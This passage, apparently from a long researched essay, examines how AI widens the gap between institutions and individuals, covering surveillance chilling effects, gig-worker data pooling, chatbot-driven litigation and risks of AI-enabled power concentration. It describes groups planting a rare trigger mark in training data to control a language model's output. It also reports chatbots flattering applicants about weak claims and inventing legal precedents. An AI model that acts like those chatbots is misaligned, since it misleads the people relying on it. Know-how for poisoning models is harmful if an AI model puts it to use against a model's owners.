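If a courier firm with a published rate cuts it from £10 to £9.50 a delivery, every courier knows and loses the same amount. Many platforms instead calculate a separate offer for each job. Suppose the offers average £10 with a standard deviation of £4, and the firm lowers the average by 50p. A courier who compares 100 jobs before the cut with 100 jobs after it can estimate the change with a standard error of

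4 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ £0.57

The 50p cut is smaller than the £0.57 standard error in the courier's own records. If 200 couriers with similar jobs pool their records, they have the data the firm has had all along. The standard error falls to 0.57 / √200 ≈ £0.04, which makes the cut unmistakable.

It is plausible that personalisation hides shared grievances, as Farrell and Fourcade described among borrowers with low phone batteries, but the argument rests more on examples like this one than on measurement. Individual treatment also doesn't always keep people from acting together. In 2020, English students each got their own grade from the exam formula and still protested against it together.

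### What people stopped reading after the Snowden leaks

Researchers have more data on the second worry. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear that someone is watching or might punish them. It is hard to measure because researchers have to count things people didn't do. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). This gave researchers a date on which many people learned about surveillance that had been running for years.

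Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, chose 48 Wikipedia articles on topics from a government list of terrorism-related keywords, then counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The analysis fitted one straight line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after:

views = b₀ + b₁ × month + b₂ × after + b₃ × months since the leaks + error

Here "after" is 0 before the leaks and 1 from then on, so b₂ measures the sudden jump or drop and b₃ measures the change in trend.

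Views immediately dropped by over 30%. Some of this came from the article on Hamas, which had about 929,000 views in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during fighting in Gaza, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25%, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15%, so the leaks could account for roughly 10 percentage points of the drop. A comparison group of articles on domestic security, such as those on government agencies, had no statistically significant drop.

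In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked 282 Google search terms in eleven countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 people each rated how much trouble one term might cause. Searches for terms that raters thought could get someone in trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10%. Outside the United States, searches for personally embarrassing terms fell too. Accounts differ on the size of the effect, and Penney cites a fall of 5%. When people tweeted in 2014 that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, the statistics blog StatsChat called it "a wild exaggeration" in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014).

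Penney's analysis later became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The US Justice Department paid a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to review it. His *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) found that readership of 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. Total readership, excluding the article on Hamas, peaked in April. Penney's model allows for only one break, in June, so a fall that began in the spring for some other reason could still have appeared to be an effect of the leaks. Salzberg also added data up to 2018 and found no long-term decline from the level before the leaks.

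The dates of the peaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because an article could peak during a news event in 2012 and still lose readers in June 2013. The objection to the single break is stronger. A modest, temporary chilling effect fits both the Wikipedia and the Google data, but Penney's suggestion that the effect might be permanent looks doubtful.

Alston and Carugati cite both lines of research for the claim that people who know they may be monitored "self-censor and withdraw from association and participation". The studies support the claim about self-censorship much better than the one about withdrawal, because neither study measured whether people stopped meeting or organising, and someone who avoids reading about car bombs may still join a union.

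### Informers and trust

The best evidence about people's relations with each other comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informers in 1989, more than 1% of the population. Some counties had many more informers per head than others, partly because regional Stasi offices differed in how heavily they recruited. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, examines the informers' long-term effects by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a regional border, which were otherwise likely to be similar.

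After German reunification, people in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted strangers and institutions less. They also had lower incomes and more unemployment. The comparison could mislead if the regional governments differed in other ways that affected these outcomes, but it is much stronger evidence than comparing places with many informers to places with few.

AI surveillance might damage trust between people less than informers do, because a program can read a reading group's posts without any member betraying the others. But it can cover far more people. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, contrast digital surveillance with an older, physical kind that produced dossiers on only a little more than a third of a population. In 2013, an American could also reasonably assume that nobody would ever read most of what the NSA collected, but that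 assumption is less safe now that a language model could read it.

However, a system can't deter people who don't know about it, so an institution that keeps its AI secret may cause no chill until someone exposes it. The research on Google searches measured the response to surveillance becoming public, not to surveillance itself. Once people know about the AI, secret rules could make the chill worse, since nobody can tell which posts or friendships are safe. The direction of the older findings probably carries over to AI, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

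A lawsuit filed in October 2025 offers some direct evidence. The United Auto Workers and two other American unions sued over the government's use of AI and other tools to search the social media of people in the country on visas. The unions say that among United Auto Workers members who answered a survey and knew of the programme, more than 60% had changed what they did on social media. The unions collected these answers for their own case, and worried members were probably more likely to reply. The answers are still relevant because a union's work depends on members speaking up together.

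### Drivers who pooled their records

Some of the best examples of collective oversight come from platform workers, who get jobs such as deliveries or taxi rides through an app. Software assigns their work, sets their pay and sometimes dismisses them, but it also leaves each worker with a detailed record.

In 2020, workers for Shipt, an American grocery delivery company, suspected that a new formula had cut their pay. Under the old formula, workers earned $5 plus 7.5% of the order's value, or $12.50 for a $100 order. Shipt didn't publish the new one. Dana Calacci, then a researcher at MIT, built a tool that let workers text in screenshots of their pay. About 200 workers sent in records of more than 5,000 orders, and the tool compared their pay with what they would have earned under the old formula. About 40% of the workers were earning at least 10% less. The others had not lost that much,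 so workers could not have settled the matter by asking a few colleagues.

Uber drivers in Britain did something similar on a larger scale. They used their legal right to a copy of their data, and 258 of them shared records of 1.5 million trips with Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford, who published the results in 2025. After Uber began varying pay and prices by algorithm in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. On a £20 fare, the rise in the median would cost the driver 80p. Drivers who ask for their data may not be typical, but the study could compare how Uber treated the same group over time. The records showed what Uber paid, but not exactly how its algorithm set each offer.

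Drivers had to sue for some of this information. British and Portuguese drivers, supported by a union, brought cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In April 2023, the Amsterdam appeal court ordered the companies to explain automated decisions that affected drivers' work and pay. Ola had to disclose information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it kept on drivers. Dutch courts rejected the companies' argument that drivers were abusing their data rights to help the union build its case. Later that year, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully.

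The proposed changes to the GDPR could revive the companies' argument. That would matter more to a group than to most individuals. A driver who gets no reply loses one file, while a union that gets 20 replies instead of 250 may be unable to detect a pay cut.

Researchers have also designed tools to make pooling easier. *Gig2Gether* (2025) describes one for workers on many platforms, including remote workers who may never meet a colleague in person.

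The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives workers some of this information without a lawsuit. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems they use and the main factors behind the systems' decisions. A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms may not use personal data to predict whether someone will join a union or take collective action, and they must give workers a way to contact each other privately. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. A directive mostly takes effect through such laws, so what a courier can demand still depends on whether their country has passed one.

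These successes may not transfer easily to other people. A driver can have thousands of recorded trips with one company and a clear number to compare. A benefit claimant may get one decision every few years and have no colleagues who received one that week.

### Moving the model together

People can also pool their data to change how a system behaves, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues worked out how large such a group would need to be.

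Suppose a platform trains a model on its users' files. A share α of the users agree to add the same harmless mark to their files, such as an unusual dash, and to give those files the same label, such as "database administrator". They succeed if the trained model gives that label to any file with the mark. Let ξ be the share of ordinary files that already contain the mark. If the platform picks the most accurate model possible, the success rate S(α) has a lower bound, which *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives as

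S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

A small group can control what a model learns from a feature only if hardly anyone else uses that feature. If 0.5% of users take part and one ordinary file in 2,000 has the mark, the bound is 1 − 199 × 0.0005, or about 90%. Among 10,000 files, 50 marked ones would come from the group and only about five from anyone else, so the model would learn what the mark means mostly from the group. If one ordinary file in 200 had the mark, about 50 marked files would come from each side, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

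Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, training a language model to tag each one with up to ten skills. When the simulated group inserted a rare dash after every 20 words and changed the label, it could reliably control the model's output by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés (under 0.5%). When the group could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label, or 1–5% of the whole dataset. Even then, it could get the skill onto the model's list but not consistently into first place.

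The difference matters outside job platforms. A freelancer may be able to choose their own skill labels, but a benefits agency decides which past claims count as fraud. Claimants who can't change those labels have much less influence on what the model learns. Changing their answers together could also get them accused of fraud. The mathematics applies equally to a union and to a group committing fraud.

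People also have a reason to let others do the work. If joining costs c and outsiders still get a share γ of the benefit, joining pays only when

S(α) > c / (1 − γ)

If the burden of joining is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, joining is in a person's own interest once the success rate passes 0.4. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the success rate would have to exceed 2, which is impossible, so nobody has a selfish reason to join. A union can change this by reducing the burden or reserving some benefits for members.

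The platform can also respond. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers firms that train with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model. This protects individuals' privacy, but it might therefore also weaken their collective influence. Groups may also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) finds that results depend on how large the groups are and how compatible their aims are.

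Real campaigns have mostly used blunter methods. In one, #DeclineNow, American DoorDash couriers urged each other to turn down low-paying orders so that the software would raise its offers. They needed to know only that the software would react when enough people refused, not how it worked.

### Six meetings, on the record

Public agencies sometimes invite people to help oversee a system through hearings and workshops. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examine 22 documents from three American cases and argue that such exercises rarely limit an agency's power because of how the agency records them. The agency decides in advance what counts as input, such as attendance figures or comments on data security. A demand not to use the system at all doesn't fit these categories, so it is left out of the record. Drawing on Scott, they call this the "legibility trap".

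The first is Allegheny County's risk score for reports of child neglect. In its published answers to common questions, the county describes community engagement as a priority and counts six meetings about the project. But the outside participants listed in a separate evaluation include service providers, advocates, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which the families the model scores appear as participants. Some of those families had told researchers that the model treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting, but there is no mention in the official documents of the county considering this.

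Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents later campaigned against it through several council hearings. In September 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one member defended his vote by saying that crime victims wanted every available tool. A 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a council vote before police could adopt new surveillance technology, but let the police decide what counted as an emergency exception.

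Oakland went further. Its council can approve a surveillance tool only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: the power to say no was written into law before any dispute arose, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify each tool, and the police had to report every year. They attribute all four to years of political organising outside the city government.

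The Allegheny evidence is persuasive because the county's own documents show who was missing. The Detroit case is less clear. Petty was able to demand that the city stop, and the council heard her but voted the other way. That could mean the process filtered out her argument, or that she lost to members who thought their voters wanted the technology. Pandey and Saxena use a local radio station's report as the record of that meeting, and the report is weak evidence of how the city itself recorded what she said. They also chose their three cases to illustrate different versions of their theory, so the cases are poor evidence of how often the trap occurs.

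The researchers could compare Allegheny's claims with the list of participants only because the county had published both. Even an agency that records participation selectively leaves documents that a journalist, a researcher or a judge can use against it. Similarly, in France, members of the family benefits fund's ethics committee passed on the internal study that became evidence in court.

When Oakland police didn't hand over documents that the city's Privacy Advisory Commission had asked for, the commission's chair went to court, and a lawsuit by the group Secure Justice accused the city of breaking its own ordinance. The requests would have been easy to ignore if the law hadn't given the commission a formal role. But its nine members were volunteers with no full-time staff to chase city departments, so enforcing even a binding rule depended on someone having the time and money to do it.

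## What could narrow the gap?

The language models that let an agency read a million files can also help one person read the agency's rules. A chatbot can explain a statute, draft an appeal or search thousands of released pages. When Adam Hatcher, the judge who heads Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, tried ChatGPT, it prepared an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in under ten minutes, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. A sacked worker who has never heard of the tribunal can now learn within minutes that it exists and that they have 21 days to apply. Information Age reports that Hatcher said this had to count as "a win in terms of access to justice".

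This is a serious objection to the claim that AI makes institutions harder to understand. Jenna Burrell argued that systems are opaque partly because people lack the training to follow how they work, and a chatbot can supply some of that training for almost nothing. So far, there is good evidence that more people are starting challenges, but much less evidence that they are winning them.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

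The most detailed figures come from American federal courts. For about two decades, people without lawyers were involved in roughly 11% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8% in the year to September 2025. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought an average of 19,705 cases a year between 2015 and 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 written before chatbots were widely available, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026.

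Chatbots became available to nearly everyone at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the data can't prove AI caused the rise in self-representation. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) partly answers this objection by comparing other litigants with prisoners, who mostly can't use chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners in the same districts, or 5.7 points after allowing for earlier trends. But prisoners already filed about 90% of their petitions without a lawyer, so their rate of self-representation had little room to rise.

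The pattern across case types is more persuasive. In civil rights cases, where the plaintiff has to write a complaint, self-representation rose from 26% to 38%. It didn't rise in California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form. It fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in appeals over Social Security benefits, where representatives with capped fees already handle most claims. AI seems to matter most where writing is the obstacle and other help is scarce.

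Zhang and colleagues model the choice like this. Someone with a claim worth v can expect the following:

- with a lawyer: π_L × v − p
- alone: π_S × v − (1 − a) × d
- without suing: 0

Here π_L and π_S are the chances of winning with and without a lawyer, p is the lawyer's fee, d is the dollar value of the effort of drafting, and a is the share of that effort that AI saves. Suppose someone has a claim worth $10,000. A lawyer would win half the time and charge $6,000, for an expected loss of $1,000. Alone, they would win only 10% of the time and put in drafting effort they value at $1,500, for an expected loss of $500. So they don't sue. If AI halves the drafting effort, suing alone has an expected gain of $250, so they sue, even though their chance of winning is still only 10%.

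Something close to that seems to be happening. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored complaints by people without lawyers for signs of AI writing, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that chatbots overuse. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. But courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases that ended in a judgment and 8.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

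The comparison may be too harsh on AI. It includes only cases that have ended, and flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are probably newer on average. Newer cases that have already ended are more likely to be ones a judge threw out quickly. People who rely on a chatbot may also have had weaker cases to begin with. If the chance of winning stays the same while filings double, about twice as many people will win. But ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites a finding that before chatbots, from 1998 to 2017, plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time.

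Poorer people seem to have gained less than others. The share of self-represented plaintiffs who got the filing fee waived because they couldn't afford it fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with Cohen-Sasson's quarterly averages, this implies that filings by people with a waiver rose by roughly 30%, compared with roughly 70% for people who paid the fee.

### Cheap appeals against insurers

Hardly anyone in the United States appeals a health insurance denial. The startup Claimable uses AI to write appeal letters for about $50 each, and sometimes sends copies to executives, politicians and journalists. According to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog relaying a Bloomberg report, about 4,000 patients have used it and about three in four got their denials reversed. Time (2026) reports the founder's own figures of an 80% success rate and more than $30 million recovered. The other figures below come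 from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* and from IntuitionLabs, a software vendor.

| Group | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace plans, 2023 | Under 1% | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
| Claimable's users | All | About 75% |

Claimable's users did much better than people with marketplace plans but no better than people with Medicare Advantage, the private version of public insurance for older Americans. These groups had different kinds of denials, so the table can't show whether AI writes better appeals. The larger benefit may be that more people appeal. If an insurer denies 1,000 claims, ten people appeal and 44% of them succeed, about four people get their money. If cheap letters led 100 people to appeal, 30 would get their money even if only 30% of appeals succeeded.

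The nonprofit Counterforce Health writes free insurance appeal letters and sends copies to state regulators so they can spot patterns of denials, which could help with collective oversight as well as individual appeals. Claimable has been negotiating with drugmakers and hospitals to appeal on patients' behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Drugmakers gain when insurers pay for their drugs, so this help may reach patients with expensive prescriptions first.

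Similar figures for benefit appeals are harder to find, but claimants clearly have something to gain. Before the hearing, DWP conceded 20% of appeals against first decisions on Personal Independence Payment and 47% of appeals that followed a review of an existing award. CPAG's *Why appeal?*, advice from a British anti-poverty charity, explains that DWP may have relied on an inaccurate medical report or overlooked evidence. A chatbot could help a claimant check such a report line by line and list the errors.

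### What happens when the complaints arrive

Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025, from 2,264 to 3,490 (European Ombudsman, 2026). The office thinks this is partly because chatbots suggest it to people who ask for help. It opened 492 inquiries, up from 415, so inquiries per 100 complaints fell from about 18 to 14. Some of the extra complaints may have been outside its powers, but it also had more to read.

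The Fair Work Commission has had a harder time. Its workload has risen by more than 70% in three years, and Hatcher attributes most of this to AI. The government also expanded the tribunal's powers in this period, but Hatcher thinks the rise came from the traditional kinds of claim (HFW, *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*). In research for the Commission, about 40% of the applicants surveyed said they had used generative AI (Hall & Wilcox, *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims*, 2026). The researchers found that chatbots flattered applicants about their prospects. The chatbots also steered people who couldn't claim unfair dismissal towards a different kind of claim (Wolters Kluwer, 2026).

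Weak claims used to be easier to spot. Hatcher says AI can give a hopeless case a "sheen of legal plausibility", so staff take longer to recognise it and people with good cases wait longer. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority told Capital Brief (2026) that AI-written complaints can include irrelevant material or arguments that don't apply in Australian law. In American courts, Shah and Levy found that cases involving people without lawyers end no faster than before but produce more paperwork. By mid-2025, the average court was handling 158% more filings, orders and other entries from the first six months of such cases.

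Chatbots also invent legal precedents. One database recorded 52 court rulings about improper uses of AI in February 2026, up from two a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. Such mistakes can be expensive for the person who trusted the chatbot. The law firm Ashurst advises Australian employers to seek costs from applicants who use AI to pursue claims they can't win.

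Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to say so, and to check personally, without a second AI tool, that every case it cites exists and supports the point. This is reasonable, but it is easier for an employer's lawyer than for a sacked worker with no access to a law library. HFW reports that the Commission has also shortened its conciliation sessions and focused them on reaching a settlement, with less attention to who is right. So applicants may find it easier to reach the tribunal but harder to get a proper hearing. However, *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) mentions a worker without a lawyer who recently won a case with AI's help.

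An institution that can't hire more staff may automate its replies. If a reviewer with 50 hours gets 100 appeals, each one gets half an hour. If the number triples, each gets ten minutes, and a machine-written draft becomes very tempting. The Commission rules out generative AI for its decisions, but APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission* records that in October 2026 it disclosed using AI agents for administrative work and AI to sort workplace agreements for staff. An insurer has less reason to limit its use of AI. If one model writes the denial, another writes the appeal and a third rejects it, the patient may be no closer to a person who can change the decision.

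### What an assistant can't see

A chatbot can draw only on what an institution has published or what the user gives it. A claimant who asks why DWP's fraud model picked their request will get an answer based on the public record, with the same 17 gaps. The chatbot might suggest a recent change of address or a new bank account as the reason, but this would be another folk theory, though more fluently worded.

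Confident wrong answers can also make people trust correct ones less. The Belgian Pensions Ombudsman describes complaints from people who asked a chatbot about their pension and then got a different answer from the pension service (European Pensions, *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*).

The claimant can often get their own file and upload it to a chatbot, but then the chatbot's provider learns about their health, debts and dispute. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations for several months, including ones users had deleted. In Australia, putting documents from a Fair Work case into a public chatbot could breach a confidentiality order and be an offence, according to Clayton Utz's *Mopping up AI Slop* (2026). People can avoid sharing the file with a provider by running a model on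 their own computer, but that takes skill and equipment, and the models they can run are usually weaker.

AI could help watchdogs more than individuals. A researcher could use it to compare thousands of entries in a public register from one year to the next and find every answer an agency had removed. AI can also draft freedom of information requests, but it can't force an agency to answer them. For example, a British government department can refuse a request that would cost it more than £600 to answer, which it counts as 24 hours of work.

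### Watching back

Some people would rather give everyone the same powers of observation that institutions have than restrict those powers. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, anyone can, and police headquarters has cameras inside too. Brin expected the cameras to come either way and preferred the second city's arrangement, which he called reciprocal transparency.

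The engineer Steve Mann had been building and wearing cameras since the 1980s. In 2003 Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman used the word "sousveillance", from the French "sous" ("under"), to describe people watching those with power over them. They took visible cameras into shops that filmed their customers, and the staff often objected.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Wired* in 2008 that equal information doesn't produce equal power. Suppose a police officer stops you and asks for identification. With your name, the officer can search databases, start a record on you or put you on a watch list. If you see the officer's identification in return, you can't do anything comparable. Schneier therefore favoured openness for governments and privacy for ordinary people.

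Brin replied that he had never expected information alone to be enough. People hold the powerful to account by acting together through courts, newspapers and campaign groups, and to do that they need to see what the powerful are doing. He also doubted that privacy laws would stop governments and rich companies from looking, because nobody could tell whether they were complying.

Schneier seems right about the individual. If DWP published its whole fraud model, a claimant could work out why the model had flagged them, but DWP would still decide when to pay. Brin has a better case when people can take what they learn to someone with authority, as the Uber drivers who pooled their records could by going to court.

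Evidence from policing fits both views. In 2020 a teenager, Darnella Frazier, filmed the Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on George Floyd's neck. The police had first described the death as a "medical incident". The video helped convict Chauvin of murder, but the conviction also required prosecutors and a jury. In Washington, DC, researchers randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 officers and found no clear effect on use of force or complaints. The police department controlled those recordings, so the experiment tested something closer to Brin's first city.

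### Limiting what institutions can see

Alston and Carugati see privacy technology as a faster corrective than law because people can adopt it without waiting for a court or parliament. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient of a message can read it. When American prosecutors demanded a user's records from the messaging service Signal in 2016, it could give them only the dates the account was created and last connected.

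Governments can oppose strong encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud storage to new British users, after the government secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. The government's concern is real, since encryption also hides evidence of child abuse and other crimes.

Claimants have to tell a benefits agency about their income to get paid, so encryption doesn't help them much, but they could tell the agency less. With selective disclosure, an employer or tax office digitally signs a statement such as "this person earned less than £800 in March". The claimant passes it on, and the agency can check that the signature is real without seeing the payslip, the employer's name or the exact wage. The EU's planned digital identity wallets have to support this kind of disclosure. Selective disclosure suits a benefit with an income threshold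 better than one that falls gradually as income rises, where the agency needs the actual figure. It also leaves the agency with less information for spotting someone who has claimed under two names.

Legal limits on linking records let each agency keep what it needs but stop it from freely combining those records with what others hold. These limits can protect people from enforcement and keep them willing to ask for help. From 2008, the Secure Communities programme sent US immigration authorities the fingerprints of people arrested by local police. Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang compared counties that joined at different times and found that Hispanic citizens became less likely to sign up for food stamps and subsidised health insurance. These citizens were entitled to the help and couldn't be deported, but they may have feared exposing relatives or friends.

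Keeping agencies' records separate leads to more mistakes that linked records would have caught. France's family benefits fund can fill in people's income declarations only because employers and other agencies share their data with it. Without such links, claimants would have to report more themselves, some would get it wrong, and some fraud would go unnoticed. A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. It could let an agency use shared records to calculate a payment or find people who are owed one, but forbid it from passing those records to the police or immigration officers without a court order. The weak point is enforcement, as it was when ICE received addresses from tax records before a judge stopped the practice.

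### Making the agency bear the cost of its mistakes

A government could instead let agencies keep their data but make them prove that they interpret it correctly. This works best where the harm comes from a decision about money. It would do less for people who already have immigration officers at their door. Limiting the sharing of addresses protects them better.

American law has had a rule like this since 1988. Before a federal agency cuts someone's benefit because two databases disagree, it generally has to verify the information independently, tell the person what it found and give them time to respond, usually 30 days. Under Robodebt, a mismatch was enough to trigger a demand for repayment unless the claimant could explain it.

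The real cost of such a rule is smaller than the agency's loss of income. In the earlier example, an agency sends 100 demands for £1,000 each. Forty are wrong, but 30 of the people wrongly billed give up and pay, so it collects £90,000. If it had to prove each debt first, checking would cost £50 a case, or £5,000 in total, and it could prove only 50 of the 60 real debts because some employers have closed. It would collect £50,000 and keep £45,000 after paying for the checks. Its income would halve, but £30,000 of the lost money was never owed. The true cost would be the other £15,000, made up of £10,000 in real debts it couldn't prove and £5,000 for the checks.

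Another safeguard is to keep paying people until they have had a hearing. Suppose 100 people appeal against losing £400 a month, 40 of them are entitled to it, and a hearing takes three months. If the agency stops payments first, those 40 each go without £1,200 that they may need for rent. If it keeps paying, it gives £72,000 to the other 60 and may never get much of it back. A one-month wait would cut that to £24,000, so quick hearings make this safeguard much cheaper. A surge in AI-written appeals would make it more expensive.

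The US Social Security Administration provides some evidence of what gentler recovery costs. It normally pauses recovery while it considers a request to review or waive an overpayment. If someone made no such request, it used to withhold their whole monthly benefit until they had repaid the debt. In March 2024 it reduced the withholding to 10% of the benefit. A year later it announced a return to 100%, which it estimated would recover about $7 billion more over ten years, and then settled on 50%. The $7 billion estimate counts every alleged overpayment as real, so the true saving would be smaller.

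Random checks spread the burden of being investigated more evenly. They also provide an unbiased measure of how many mistakes there are and who makes them, which a risk model can't. The US tax authority audits some returns at random for this purpose. In 2023 Hadi Elzayn and colleagues used those audits to study its ordinary ones, which software helps to select. They estimated that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited, and found that differences in how much tax people underpaid didn't explain the gap. The authority later said it would change how it selected returns from people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers.

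Random checks find much less fraud per check than checks chosen by a good model, and they take up the time of people who have given no cause for suspicion. An agency could use a model to choose nine in ten of its checks and choose the rest at random. It would lose at most a tenth of the fraud the model would have found, and it would gain evidence about the people the model never picks.

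## Could the gap lead to a lasting loss of human influence?

Rules that require an agency to prove its case, or that limit what it can share, work only if a court, parliament or regulator can enforce them. Some researchers fear that AI will weaken these bodies too, and that people won't be able to reverse the loss. They describe two outcomes. In power concentration, a small group gains control that many people used to share. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step until nobody, not even presidents and company bosses, steers the economy or the state.

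A dictator can die, lose a war or have a change of heart, but if no human is in control, there is nobody to replace or persuade. AI hasn't brought about either outcome so far, but there is evidence about some of the steps that might lead to them.

### People who could refuse

A ruler can't watch, tax and arrest a whole country alone. In 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 staff. Counting informers, roughly one East German in 60 worked for it in some way. Yet on 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but their commanders held back, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed within days.

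Refusal can spread quickly from a few people, and the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one of them. Suppose each of 100 people will protest once enough others have. The boldest needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on to the most cautious, who needs 99. All 100 end up protesting. But if police quietly detain the person who needed one other, the boldest protests alone and the remaining 98 stay at home, though they are as willing to protest as before.

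Real crowds have many people at each level of caution, so detaining one person rarely matters. But a state that could find the few hundred people who would go first might prevent a large protest without knowing much about anyone else. The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People had hidden what they thought, so even the secret police didn't know how many would join.

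AI could make rulers less dependent on other people in two ways. Software can monitor messages and footage, work that once required informers and clerks, which makes the population more legible to the state. Machines might also take over the work of soldiers and police. That would remove people who could refuse an order, even if the state learned nothing new about anyone.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

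In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that AI can help a government suppress unrest. They combined records of almost 3 million Chinese government purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in their area, local police bought more facial-recognition AI and more of the high-resolution cameras it relies on.

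Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if AI caused unrest. The researchers used the weather to get around this, because it affects whether people protest and police can't control it. In outline, they estimated

unrest = b₀ + b₁ × weather + b₂ × AI + b₃ × (weather × AI) + other factors + error

Here "weather" measures how far local conditions favour unrest, and "AI" is how much facial recognition the area's police had bought by the previous quarter. If b₃ is negative, the same weather leads to less unrest where police have more AI. For example, a fine spring might bring ten extra protests to a city with little facial recognition and six to a city with a lot of it. (These numbers are invented.)

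Beraja and colleagues found that unrest rose less where police had more AI. They found no such pattern for facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. So the result probably isn't just due to people protesting less in richer or more high-tech cities.

The study can't fully separate the effects of facial recognition from those of other measures the same police forces took, such as installing cameras or making more arrests. It also counts only unrest that reached the news, though the researchers argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local disputes.

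Police forces that bought more surveillance AI later hired fewer people and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is some evidence that surveillance technology can reduce a state's need for officers, though it doesn't show that the remaining officers became less able to refuse orders.

The purchases also strengthened the companies that made the AI. Two years after its first police contract from an area with a lot of recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control people can therefore help pay for better AI, some of which it may use for the same purpose. But Beraja and colleagues caution that their findings don't mean China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

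In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite some of the world's densest camera networks. Police used phone data and facial recognition to track down participants. Within weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions, although the virus was also spreading too fast to contain. Surveillance made protest riskier but not impossible, and it didn't make the government immune to public pressure.

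### Taking power with fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, that AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Past coups have usually needed many soldiers and officials to go along with them.

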